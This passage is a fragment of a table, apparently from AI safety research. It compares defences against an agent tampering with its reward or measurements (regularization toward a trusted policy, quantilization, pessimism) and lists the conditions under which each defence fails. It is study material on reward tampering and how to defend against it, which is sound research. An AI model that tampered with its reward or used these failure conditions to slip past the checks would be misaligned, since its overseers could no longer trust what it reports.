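| Regularization toward a trusted policy | adds a penalty to $C$ | a large gain outweighs it, or it blocks useful changes too |
| Quantilization | replaces the threshold with a limit of $1/q$ times the base rate | the base policy tampers, or the agent quantilizes each step separately |
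| Pessimism | raises it to about $\beta$ in the two-model example | tampering has already happened, or every model shares the leak |
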